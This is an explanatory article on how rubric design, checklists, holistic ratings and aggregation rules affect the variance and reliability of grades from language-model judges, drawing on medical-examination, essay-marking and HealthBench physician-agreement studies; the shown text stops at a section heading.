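# Rubrics, checklists and broad principles in model-based evaluation: where grades vary and how to steady them

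## What rubrics, checklists and principles are, and the ways a grade can vary

In model-based evaluation, a language model, called the judge, grades work that a simple program cannot, such as essays, medical advice, research summaries and the replies of other language models. Developers use the grades to rank systems, decide which outputs to release, and provide a reward signal in training. Most judges work from a rubric, a set of written grading criteria, but people disagree about what makes a good one. Some designers write long lists of exact requirements to leave little room for opinion. Others suspect that the lists themselves make grades erratic, and prefer a few broad principles that the judge must apply to each case.

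"Erratic" grading can mean that a judge gives the same answer a different score on a second run, or that two judges disagree even though each is consistent. A rubric that leads judges to fail good work every time is also faulty, but that error is consistent rather than erratic.

### One answer, three rubrics

Suppose a science teacher asks why a glass of iced water gets wet on the outside on a humid day, and a pupil writes, "The cold glass makes water vapour in the air turn into liquid. This is condensation." The judge receives the task, the answer and a rubric as text in its prompt, and its output depends on the rubric.

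A checklist is a rubric made only of yes/no items. One for this question might have six:

1. The water comes from the air.
2. The glass is colder than the air around it.
3. Vapour turns into liquid.
4. The answer names condensation.
5. Humid air contains more vapour.
6. The glass must be colder than the dew point, the temperature at which vapour in the air starts to condense.

Suppose the judge answers yes to items 1 to 4 and no to items 5 and 6. An aggregation rule then turns these verdicts into one grade. A weighted sum adds up the weights of the items marked yes and divides by the sum of all the weights, so with equal weights the pupil gets 4/6, or 0.67. Under an all-must-pass rule, the pupil fails with the same verdicts.

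The teacher could instead give the judge a scale from 1 to 5 with a description of each level: 5 for a correct and complete explanation, 4 for a correct one with a single gap, 3 for the right process half explained, 2 for a relevant fact with no explanation, and 1 for a wrong answer or no answer. Or the teacher could write three principles: the answer's claims should be true, a reader who did not know the reason should learn it from the answer, and the answer should address the question asked.

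| Rubric | What the judge returns | Grade from 0 to 1 | Where another judge might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-item checklist | yes, yes, yes, yes, no, no | 0.67 | Item 2: "the cold glass" implies a comparison with the air but never makes it |
| Scale with descriptions | 4 | 0.75 | Whether silence about humidity is one gap or half the question |
| Three principles | 7 out of 10 | 0.70 | How much "on a humid day" matters to the question as asked |

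The grades differ between the rows even though the pupil's answer is the same and the judge's opinion of it is much the same. Differences of this kind make up between-rubric variance. The last column shows that every form leaves something to the judge's discretion. With a checklist, the judge uses that discretion when interpreting individual items.

These forms have names in education. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for this kind of grading, defines a rubric as criteria plus descriptions of levels of performance. Holistic grading gives one overall judgement of an answer, while analytic grading judges several items separately and combines the results. An item may be binary (met or unmet), ordinal (ordered levels) or nominal (categories without an order, such as "too short", "about right" and "too long"). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*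 (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds the word "atomic" for items reduced to a minimal yes/no proposition. It treats holistic rubrics as a forerunner of true rubrics, but teachers have long counted them as rubrics. The broader usage is more helpful, because the narrower one would exclude the simplest alternative to a checklist from the comparison.

### How detailed the text is, and how the judge applies it

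How detailed a rubric is and whether the judge grades item by item (analytic grading) or as a whole (holistic grading) are separate choices, though they are easily confused. For example, someone could put all six items about the wet glass in one prompt and ask for a single mark, which is holistic grading with a detailed rubric. Someone could also grade a brief rubric analytically by sending each of the three principles in a separate call and averaging the results.

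In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND tested grading methods that differ in the rubric's text, in how the judge applies it, or in both. Their "single rubric" method puts the instructions and the whole scoring scale into one call and gets one score back. The "list-of-items" method reuses the same template but makes a separate call for each required element and adds up the yes/no verdicts, so it mainly changes how the judge applies the text. In "metaprompting", a model changes the text by rewriting the rubric to add a persona, concrete rules and worked edge cases. "Criteria decomposition" breaks a descriptive rubric into a weighted tree of sub-criteria, which changes both the text and how the judge applies it. If criteria decomposition does badly, the result alone doesn't show whether the extra detail or the splitting was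 to blame.

One halfway case is a judge that returns several sub-scores in a single call. One general impression may then influence all of them, which measurement specialists call a halo. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had models score essays on five competencies and found that scoring each competency in a separate call halved the halo.

All of this is pointwise grading, in which the judge scores one answer on its own. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise grading needs a second answer and gives no absolute level, so it cannot establish whether an answer is good enough to pass. Its verdicts can also look more decisive than the evidence allows. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated the same comparisons 50 times on 29 questions with two small, older OpenAI models. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against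 the majority verdict for their question, while the two answers' average pointwise scores differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 on a ten-point scale. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so the 13.6% figure is a stress-test result and weak evidence about ordinary use.

### Splitting up the variance

Imagine a full experiment: many answers, several rubrics for the same task, several judges, and every combination graded more than once. The spread of all the resulting scores then splits into parts:

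total variance = answers + rubrics + judges + interactions + runs

The answers' part of the variance is the part evaluators want, since it reflects how much the answers differ as the graders see them. The rubrics' part is large if marks are consistently lower under one rubric than another, and the judges' part is large if one judge consistently gives lower marks than another. Interactions are differences that depend on the combination of these factors. Two judges may give the same average mark but rank the answers differently (answer by judge), long answers may score well under one rubric and poorly under another (answer by rubric), and a judge may be harsh under one rubric and mild under another (rubric by judge). Run-to-run variance is the variation that remains when the same judge grades the same answer again under the same rubric.

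Reliability is then the answers' share:

reliability = answers' variance / total variance

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies this old arithmetic to tests of code-writing models and traces it to generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement. The theory has two versions of the ratio, and *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, reports both. The absolute version, given above, counts a judge's general harshness as error, so it is the one needed when there is a pass mark. The relative version leaves harshness out, since a judge who takes a point off everybody does not change the ranking.

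An experiment can only separate the effects of factors it varies. The essay study crossed 300 writers with two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods, for 14,400 scores in all, but it had only one score per combination, so it cannot separate the highest-order interaction from pure error. This limit is more serious when there is only one judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that one judge under one prompt has no variance component of its own. Its errors merge into the components for answers, items and the residual, and no statistic computed afterwards can separate them.

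A small invented case makes the difference between judges and runs concrete. Two judges grade one answer three times each, out of ten.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Variance over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Judge B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Run-to-run variance is 1 for each judge. The judges' means are three points apart, so the variance of the means is 4.5. Run noise contributes 1/3 to that figure (the variance of 1 divided by three runs), which leaves a between-judge variance of about 4.2. More runs would give more precise estimates of Judge A's mean, near 8, and Judge B's, near 5, but would not bring the two closer together.

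The table cannot show what kind of difference this is because it covers only one answer. If Judge A gives a second answer 6 on average and Judge B gives it 3, the three-point gap repeats and Judge B is simply stricter. If Judge A instead gives it 4 and Judge B gives it 7, both judges average 6 over the two answers, so neither is stricter, but they disagree about which answer is better. Adding a constant to one judge's grades would fix only the first kind of difference.

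### How large the parts are in practice

Verdicts on single yes/no items can vary little from run to run. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports five passes over a set of chemistry answers with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each verdict. The verdict changed at least once for about 3% of the answer–item pairs, all of which had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Luna, a language model, was less consistent in a spot check. Two runs agreed on 71 of 82 pairs, though some of those pairs came from items with several levels.

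Small variations in single verdicts may still affect a ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, repeated each model-graded metric ten times on 200 cases per task. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the gap between good and bad systems, but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent systems in the ranking.

Estimates of the judges' share of score variance differ far more. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model configurations grade 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The answers accounted for 95.6% of score variance, the judges for 0.2% and the interaction between the two for 4.3%. Lin averaged three runs first, so these figures include little run-to-run noise. In Sunkavalli's study, twelve judges graded Brazilian school essays with the official rubric, and the judges accounted for 16.7% of the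 variance, second only to the essays. The strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Much of the difference between the studies might be because essays are harder to grade precisely than physics answers, or because two-thirds of Lin's questions came with an official answer that the judge could consult.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows interactions between the judge and the model being graded. Five models graded their own and one another's answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions. The small Qwen model gave its own answers 8.02 out of ten, level with the highest score it gave any model. Claude gave those same answers 5.99, its lowest score for any of the five. But Claude gave higher scores than Qwen did to the answers from Gemini, GPT and Claude itself, so a difference in strictness cannot explain the gap.

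### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement, the percentage of cases on which two graders give the same verdict, overstates how well they agree when most verdicts are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader gives each verdict, and dividing the result by the maximum possible improvement over chance. Rao and Callison-Burch report two judges who agreed on 78.5% of yes/no verdicts about research reports, with a kappa of 0.53, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 54%. The correction can be large. If two judges each pass 95% of items and agree on 92% of them, the agreement expected by chance is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.16.

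Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works with any number of graders and with missing grades. On an ordered scale, it gives small disagreements less weight than large ones. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

The intraclass correlation is the reliability ratio described above, estimated from a table of each grader's scores for each answer. In the form Lin uses, a value of 1 means that the judges are interchangeable. The type of variance it reflects depends on what counts as a grader. Lin's graders are different judges, so the coefficient reflects between-judge variance, while Yagubyan's are repeated runs of a single judge, so it reflects run-to-run variance.

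Normalised mean absolute error is the average distance between a judge's score and a reference score, usually an expert's, divided by the width of the scale. An error of half a point is then 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 6 and about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Dev and colleagues normalise because their four benchmarks have different scales. The measure combines run noise, strictness and misjudgement, so a larger error under one rubric does not by itself mean more variance.

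### Steady grades that are useless

A judge that gives every answer 0.85 has zero run-to-run variance and always agrees with a copy of itself, but it cannot tell an excellent answer from a blank one. The variance between answers is also zero, so the reliability formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Lin found a mild form of this. On six questions whose sources published no rubric, the intraclass correlation was 0.466, against 0.94 or more elsewhere. It was low because nearly all the answers got similar marks, with a spread roughly a fifth of the usual size. The judges did not disagree more on these questions. The typical gap between the highest and lowest judge was 0.080 of full marks, slightly less than the 0.085 and 0.092 on questions with several criteria or levels. The six questions also had the lowest run-to-run variation.

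The choice of answers can change the ratio just as much. Zhu simulated a judge that errs on 4.72% of checklist verdicts and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20, a reliability coefficient for yes/no items, went from 0.01 to 0.68. A paper that reports a drop in reliability under some rubric should therefore also report the spread of the answers, and preferably the disagreement in score points.

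Strictness is how readily a rubric and judge fail answers. The wrong level of strictness is a bias, and repeating the grading does not reveal it. Comparing the grades with known verdicts does, if the errors are split by direction. The real judge in Zhu's study accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones, so it was lenient, which cannot be seen from its overall error rate. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) recommends a similar split, between correct answers passed and flawed answers caught, and warns that if every test case contains a planted defect, a rubric that fails everything gets a perfect score. In its results, the level of strictness came mostly from the rubric and very little from the judge model, although the judges compared all belonged to one model family.

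Validity is the degree to which a grade measures the quality it is meant to measure. A checklist that counts technical terms in the wet-glass answer could be perfectly reliable and still reward a pupil who has memorised "dew point" without understanding it. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated calls made a judge's essay scores stable without making them accurate. A grade can also lack validity because the judge does not base it on the stated criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined how far judges' overall verdicts on a popular benchmark followed from their own ratings on the criteria in the prompt. For one model, those ratings left more than 90% of the variance in the verdicts unexplained.

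### The claim, and the case for expecting the opposite

The claim under test is that rigid, detailed rubrics cause high variance in grades. They could plausibly do so because each extra item adds a decision with its own borderline, as with "the cold glass" in item 2, and under a strict rule for combining verdicts, one flipped verdict can change the result. Dev and colleagues suggest that elaborately rewritten rubrics may add noise to the grading task, but they offer this as an explanation of larger errors against expert scores. They ran each method once, with the judge's random sampling turned off, so their data cannot show whether repeated grades would have varied more. *Rulers* (2026) cites earlier work in which even well-designed rubrics gave unstable judgements when researchers simply pasted them into a prompt. It proposes a more rigid method, a fixed checklist with quoted evidence for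 each verdict.

The claim predicts that, for the same answers and judges, a more detailed rubric increases the variation due to runs, judges or interactions, measured in score points. Lower marks would not support it, nor would a reliability coefficient that fell because the answers' scores were closer together.

Most people who write rubrics hold the traditional view that detail makes graders agree, because it leaves them less to interpret. Chen and colleagues include reproducibility in their definition of a rubric. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) measured how consistently a GPT-5 judge graded rubric items that models had written for checking software fixes. The judge graded each item five times, and its verdict changed at least once on 2% of 100 items by a stronger model and 9% of 100 items by a weaker one. The paper credits this consistency to its instruction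 that every item be atomic and self-contained, which is reasonable, but it had no vaguer items to compare them with.

Lin compared grading with and without parts of the marking guidance on twelve examination questions. Deleting the criteria and level descriptions while keeping the official answer left the intraclass correlation almost unchanged, at 0.888 compared with 0.880 before. Deleting the official answer as well lowered it to 0.628.

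## Checklists and overall ratings in the hands of human graders

Teachers argued about detailed marking guides long before language models could grade work. Medical educators have been comparing checklists with overall ratings the longest, because examiners in their practical examinations can easily use both to grade the same performance.

### The clinical examination

The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) is a circuit of short stations. A candidate might question an actor playing a patient at one station and stitch a wound on a model at the next. Every candidate gets the same tasks and the same amount of time, and an examiner at each station records a mark. Ronald Harden and colleagues developed the format in the 1970s to make clinical examinations depend less on the examiner. Usually a panel of experts agrees on the actions that matter at each station and writes a separate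 checklist for it, as *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* describes.

The alternative is a global rating scale, on which the examiner judges the performance as a whole. Some scales have only one line, with levels such as fail, borderline and pass. Others have several broad lines, such as handling of instruments, that can apply at any station. A checklist is therefore more detailed than a global rating and is also applied item by item, and an OSCE study usually can't separate the effects of these two differences.

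"Reliability" also has several meanings in this literature. Inter-rater reliability is agreement between examiners who watch the same performance. Inter-item reliability is how far the lines on one form rise and fall together, and inter-station reliability is how far candidates who do well at one station also do well at the others. Researchers often measure the last two with Cronbach's alpha, which for an examination with *k* stations is

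alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the station variances / variance of the total score)

Alpha is 0 when scores at different stations are unrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the station variances. It approaches 1 when the same candidates do well everywhere, because the variance of the total is then much larger than that sum. A low inter-station alpha doesn't necessarily mean that examiners disagree, since a candidate may be good at suturing and bad at taking a history. Only inter-rater reliability bears directly on the claim that detailed rubrics make graders differ.

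### Do checklists make examiners disagree?

In one early trial, 96 medical students went through the same eight stations. Examiners marked 39 students with detailed checklists and the other 57 with a single global rating per station, so the examiners giving global ratings had not just filled in a checklist. Two examiners independently assessed a subset of the students. Inter-rater and inter-station reliability were the same for both forms, and scores from both correlated about equally well with a multiple-choice test.

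Regehr and colleagues (1998) found a clearer difference when they tested 53 surgery residents at eight stations with models of operations. At each station, one surgeon filled in a task-specific checklist and then gave a global rating, while another gave only a global rating. Inter-station alpha was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.85 for the global rating alone and 0.89 for the global rating that followed a checklist. If scores had a similar spread at each station, these alphas correspond to average correlations between stations of about 0.32, 0.41 and 0.50, which differ more than the alphas do.

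The global ratings also tracked the residents' level of training better. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variance in level of training, and adding the same examiner's global rating raised this to 71%. Regehr and colleagues concluded that experts' global ratings were the better measure for examinations of this kind, and that filling in a checklist first did not improve them.

However, the two surgeons at a station used different forms, so the reported alphas can't show whether two surgeons using the same checklist would have disagreed more than two using the same rating scale. The global ratings' advantage could also come from examiners' expectations. An examiner who knew a resident's year of training, or guessed it from the resident's confidence, might have let that affect an overall rating more easily than a tick for a particular action. If examiners shared these expectations,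 both the alpha and the correlation with seniority would rise.

The largest body of evidence is a 2015 systematic review by Ilgen and three co-authors, which Sherbino summarised for clinical teachers in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*. The review covers 45 studies and 1,819 learners, and every study used both a checklist and a global rating scale.

| Pooled reliability | Global rating (95% interval) | Checklist (95% interval) | Studies, global / checklist |
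|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | 0.78 (0.71–0.83) | 0.81 (0.75–0.85) | 23 / 21 |
| Inter-item | 0.92 (0.84–0.95) | 0.66 (0–0.84) | 6 / 4 |
| Inter-station | 0.80 (0.73–0.85) | 0.69 (0.56–0.77) | 10 / 10 |

The first row matters most here, and it shows no real difference between the forms. If anything, checklists do slightly better. The inter-item advantage for global ratings is weak evidence of quality. The lines of a global scale cover related general qualities, so one good impression can raise them all, as with the halo effect that Sunkavalli measured in language models. Checklist items are meant to record different actions, so there is less reason to want their scores to correlate. The checklist figure also comes from four studies, and its interval starts at zero.

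The inter-station figures are more credible evidence for global ratings, although the two intervals overlap. One likely reason for the difference is that examiners use the same broad criteria at every station, while each station's checklist has its own easy and hard items. Scores on the two forms correlated at 0.76, so they mostly ranked learners similarly.

The review mainly covers technical skills such as surgery and endoscopy, and it excludes studies that used actors as patients. Its results may not apply to consultations, where much depends on what the candidate chooses to ask. Most of the included studies also gave little or no information about how the examiners were trained.

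Other studies also give mixed results. *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* (1997) compared operation-specific checklists, detailed global rating forms and pass/fail judgements in assessing 20 surgical residents, and reports mean inter-rater reliabilities between 0.64 and 0.72. In *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments*, every rater scored every person on every simulated paediatric emergency. Inter-rater reliability was above 0.9 for both the checklist and the global rating. Most of the variance in scores came from differences between the people being scored and from the same person doing better on some cases than others.

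In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart scans by 45 physicians, the checklist was more reliable than the overall rating. But the checklist items had five-point scales, which might explain the result, since a grader who can only answer yes or no has to mark every partial success as one or the other.

In the most direct test of checklist length, researchers added 20 items to a core OSCE checklist of 20. They found no significant difference in how consistently observers rated and no apparent effect on accuracy. Intraclass correlations for the two lists ranged from 0.43 to 0.78. This result does not show that the two lists are equivalent, and items that observers can easily see being done may not resemble items about the quality of an argument.

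Examiners can still differ a great deal under both kinds of form. *Fairness and objectivity of a multiple scenario objective structured clinical examination* tested different scenarios for the same complaint in general practice and found that the choice of scenario affected grades much less than the raters did. According to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, doctors also often disagree about which items a checklist should include and how much weight to give them, especially for physical examinations, where training and tradition affect what they think necessary. This could lead to between-rubric variance, where two panels' checklists give the same candidate different marks even though examiners apply each one consistently.

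### The expert's short cut

Much of the case against checklists is about validity. A candidate who does more of the listed actions gets more points, whether or not the situation called for them. An experienced doctor may need fewer questions because the first answers rule out most possibilities.

Suppose an exam station has a patient with chest pain and a checklist of 20 questions. A student asks all 20 and scores 20/20. A specialist asks eight well-chosen questions, reaches the right diagnosis and scores 8/20. Two examiners could agree on every tick, and the marks would still wrongly rank the student above the specialist. Adding examiners or clarifying the items wouldn't correct the ranking.

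This kind of fault might also lower inter-station reliability. If the specialist takes a shortcut at the chest-pain station but has to follow every step when inserting a catheter, their marks will vary between stations even if the examiners never disagree. Someone who saw only the lower alpha might wrongly attribute it to inconsistent grading.

The best-known evidence for the problem comes from Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. They found that rating scales reflected growing expertise but checklist scores did not. In a follow-up, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002), the group filmed 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians in two 15-minute interviews each, to work out how experts and novices interview differently. Many medical educators came to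 accept that checklists penalise trainees for becoming more direct and efficient as they gain experience.

Wood and Pugh (2019) thought the claim that checklists miss expertise had become a doctrine resting mainly on two psychiatry stations. They analysed three rounds of a nine-station examination, 27 stations in all, for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Only one station showed ratings rising with training while checklist scores did not. Both rose equally at 13 stations, and the other 13 fit neither pattern. The results don't quite show that the two forms always behave alike, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim as a general rule.

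Both findings can be right. A psychiatric interview leaves more room for short cuts than many tasks in internal medicine. Wood and Pugh's most senior candidates were also still in training, and the argument about short cuts applies most strongly to doctors who have practised for years. The generalisation from a few interviews to all checklists seems to have failed. Wood and Pugh recommend choosing a form to suit the purpose of the examination, which is also sensible advice for a language model's rubric if good answers can be reached in very different ways.

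A checklist can be too generous as well as too harsh. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) reports on the final examination of 36 medical students in Rwanda. The exam had 15 stations, each with a 20-mark checklist and a global rating of failed, borderline or passed. The checklist pass mark was 64.4%, and no student fell below it at any station, but examiners gave six global ratings of "failed". Ibrahim and colleagues take this as a sign that global ratings can reflect differences in performance that checklists miss.

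That may be so, but six is a small number out of 540 ratings, and there was no independent evidence that those students deserved to fail. At two stations every student got a "passed" rating, so the global rating could not distinguish between students there, although their checklist marks still varied.

The average global score was 94.3%, against 84.3% for the checklist. Most of this gap could come from converting the global ratings into percentages, rather than from examiners being more lenient when they rate the whole performance. A rating of "passed" became 100%, "borderline" 60% and "failed" 20%, so a student who passed a station with a few checklist marks missing still got full marks on the global scale.

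The total scores on the two forms correlated at 0.92. At single stations the correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.87, excluding the two where everyone passed. But one examiner per station filled in both forms, the checklist first, so these correlations measure how closely an examiner's two scores matched. Neither they nor the study's reliability figure, an alpha of 0.76 across the stations, shows whether another examiner would have agreed.

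### Essays

Essay marking is closer to what language models do as judges, since the grader must decide how good a text is. Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, compared the two approaches over four consecutive years at a British university. Two assessors independently marked each essay, using a holistic description of the grade levels for 212 essays and an analytic one for 62. With either description, each assessor gave both an overall score and an analytic score.

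The scores did not differ significantly between the two methods, regardless of the description used or the assessor's experience. Experienced assessors agreed more closely with the final awarded grade than less experienced ones did. Chamberlain and colleagues conclude that experience is the main factor in reliability.

The conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat further than the result. Similar scores from one person using two methods show that neither method was much harsher, and someone who has just given an essay 65 overall is unlikely to give it 45 when scoring the parts. The final grade is also an awkward standard, because if it was based on the two assessors' own marks, with more weight on the experienced assessor's, the experienced assessors would match it better even if they were no more consistent. It would be more convincing to have several experienced and several inexperienced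 assessors mark the same essays, then compare the agreement within each group.

Still, the finding fits what medical educators have observed. Sherbino describes checklists as a support for new assessors and global ratings as closer to how experts reason. Regehr and colleagues limited their recommendation to ratings by experts. If that's right, how much a checklist's detail helps depends on what the grader already knows, and a comparison that uses only experts will tend to make checklists look unnecessary.

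The wider literature on essays does not give a firmer answer. In *A systematic review of rubric types*, Ellison (2026) set out to compare rubric types across 63 studies in higher education, but notes that the diversity of designs makes their effects hard to evaluate systematically. "Analytic rubric" can mean four broad headings in one study and thirty exact requirements in another.

Graders can also differ in how they turn an opinion into a number. *Entrustability Scales* (2016), an article about assessing trainee doctors at work, cites research suggesting that raters disagree more about how to read the scale than about how well a trainee performed. Two assessors may agree that an essay is competent but unoriginal, yet one gives it 62 and the other 68. A rubric that describes the levels better could bring their marks closer without changing what either thinks of the essay. A longer list of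 things to look for might not help.

### Physicians grading a model's answers

Human graders still disagree when they answer yes or no to each item instead of choosing a number. In HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, language models answer questions about health and a judge grades the answers against written criteria. To check the judge, OpenAI also had physicians grade some answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians, each on whether one answer met one criterion. The verdicts covered 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion, usually with two physicians each, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

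Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance in the verdicts, coded as 1 for met and 0 for not met, into three parts. "Rubric identity" accounted for 15.8%, the physician for 2.4% and the residual for 81.8%.

Rubric identity means which of 34 criteria the physician was applying, or what checklists usually call the item. The 15.8% arises because answers met some criteria more often than others. If 95% of answers met a criterion about polite tone and 50% met one about asking for missing information, the criterion would explain a good deal of the variance in the verdicts even if physicians always agreed. The figure is therefore not the share of noise caused by the rubric's wording.

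The 2.4% is the share due to some physicians being generally more lenient than others. It's much smaller than the judges' share in Sunkavalli's essay study, though the task and scale were different. Unusually harsh or lenient physicians also had little effect on the disagreement rate. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven whose marking stood out most, the rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

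The residual is the hardest to interpret. Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as a mixture of "pattern noise", where physicians react differently to particular cases, and "occasion noise", where the same physician might decide differently on another day. But their model has no separate term for the answer, so the residual also includes real differences in quality, such as when one answer plainly meets a criterion and another plainly doesn't.

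A rough estimate from their figures suggests that most of the 81.8% residual is disagreement between physicians, but calling all of it noise would be an overstatement. The variance of two physicians' verdicts is 0.5 if they split (1 and 0) and 0 if they agree. On average about 22% of pairs split, so disagreement within cases contributes about 0.11 to a total variance of 0.181, or 61%. Subtracting the 2.4% for general leniency leaves about 58%. The other 23 percentage points or so of the residual must be differences between cases on which the physicians agreed.

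In a separate analysis, Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method. Groups of criteria differed modestly, with physicians disagreeing on 30.0% of cases about seeking context and 19.2% of those about hedging. Most of what made a particular case contentious therefore depended on more than the criterion alone, possibly on how the criterion applied to a particular answer. For example, an answer might mention a warning sign so mildly that one physician counts it and another doesn't.

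Three language models classified the wording of each criterion as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgement). Physicians disagreed more often when the wording was more normative, but this explained only about 1.2% of the variation in disagreement, and the models agreed with one another only moderately. The length of a criterion had no significant effect.

This is mild evidence against both strong positions. Longer criteria did not noticeably worsen disagreement, and more factual ones would not have removed most of it. But the analysis compares criteria about different subjects, and no criterion appears in both a vague and a precise version. It covers only 34 criteria, and physicians had already reached a consensus on all of them, so the worst ones may have been excluded. Testing the effect of rewording would require giving the same graders, human or model, two versions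 of the same rubric. The data also can't be used to compare long lists with overall ratings, because every verdict concerned a single yes/no item.

The quality of the answer mattered more. Physicians disagreed on only 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94%, but on 38.5% where it was below half. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the overall pattern as an inverted U, in which physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree on borderline ones. The figures show the agreement on good answers more clearly than the agreement on bad ones, because the bottom group includes both answers that nearly every physician failed and answers that split them almost equally.

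This pattern is partly arithmetical, because physicians who all vote "met" can't disagree, and a pass rate near 50% requires a lot of disagreement. To reduce the circularity, Borgohain and Mariathas repeated the analysis with each case left out of its own quality estimate. The relationship remained but explained 3.0% of the variation instead of 8.3%. Borderline answers therefore do divide physicians, but the effect is smaller than the raw numbers suggest. Any rubric will also look less reliable when the test answers are chosen to be close to the pass mark.

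Missing information mattered about as much. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Where the uncertainty was avoidable, because context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases. Where medicine had no clear answer, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no marked uncertainty. Perhaps doctors can agree that an answer handled a known uncertainty well, but fill in missing facts about a patient in different ways. If so, graders need a fuller description of the patient, which no change to the rubric would supply. Even that would have a limited effect, because the tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

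No physician graded the same case twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement came from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas point to a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who looked again at cases of atypia, a borderline diagnosis, repeated their earlier verdict only 53% of the time. If physicians grading chatbots are similar, much of the apparent disagreement between them is each physician's own inconsistency. That would also affect how to judge GPT-4.1, the model OpenAI used as a grader, which agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

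## How the verdicts on single items are combined into a score

The physicians who checked HealthBench gave verdicts on single criteria, but a grade usually combines many verdicts. When some verdicts are wrong, adding more criteria can make the grade steadier or less steady, depending on the rule used to combine them.

### Ten items, each wrong 5% of the time

Suppose an answer meets all ten items on a checklist, but on each run the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly answering no to any given item. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so an error on one item doesn't make an error on another more likely. If yes counts as 1, no counts as 0 and *p* is the error rate, the standard deviation of one item's verdict over many runs is

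√(p(1 − p)) = √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22

Under an all-must-pass rule with *n* items, the answer passes only if the judge makes no errors at all. The chance of that, *P*, and the standard deviation of the pass/fail verdict are

P = (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

√(P(1 − P)) = √(0.60 × 0.40) ≈ 0.49

The judge gets 95% of the item verdicts right but fails this good answer in about four runs out of ten, and the combined verdict varies more than twice as much as the verdict on one item. Adding items increases this variation until the pass rate falls to 50%, at 13 or 14 items. After that, the verdict becomes steadier because the good answer fails more consistently. With 60 items, it fails about 95% of the time, and the standard deviation is back down to 0.21.

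An average of the ten verdicts is much steadier, since one wrong "no" takes off only a tenth of the score:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/10) ≈ 0.07

Real errors may not be independent. A judge that misreads one sentence of an answer could get several items wrong at once. If the errors on any two items have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

√(p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

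A correlation of 0.3 raises the standard deviation to about 0.13. Adding items then helps very little, because the standard deviation can't fall below √(ρp(1 − p)), about 0.12 here.

Unequal weights also make an average less steady. If the weights add up to 1 and the errors are independent, the standard deviation is

√(p(1 − p) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²))

If one item carries half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, this comes to about 0.11, roughly what an equally weighted average of three or four items would give.

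Correlation has the opposite effect when every item must pass. It makes a good answer more likely to pass, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs. With a correlation of 0.3, the answer passes about 80% of the time under the beta-binomial model, a common way to describe clustered errors. If the errors always happened together, it would pass 95% of the time.

Averaging steadies the score partly by making each item matter less, so the average's small standard deviation makes it look better than it is. If a second answer misses one of the ten items and the judge marks that item as failed 95% of the time, its average score is 0.86, against 0.95 for the good answer. That gap is only slightly larger than the noise in a single run. Under all-must-pass, the second answer passes in about 3% of runs and the good one in 60%.

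These standard deviations also assume that the judge's errors are independent from run to run. If the judge makes the same errors each time, 40% of good answers still fail at a 5% error rate, but the same ones fail every time, so the run-to-run variance is zero.

### All-must-pass in practice

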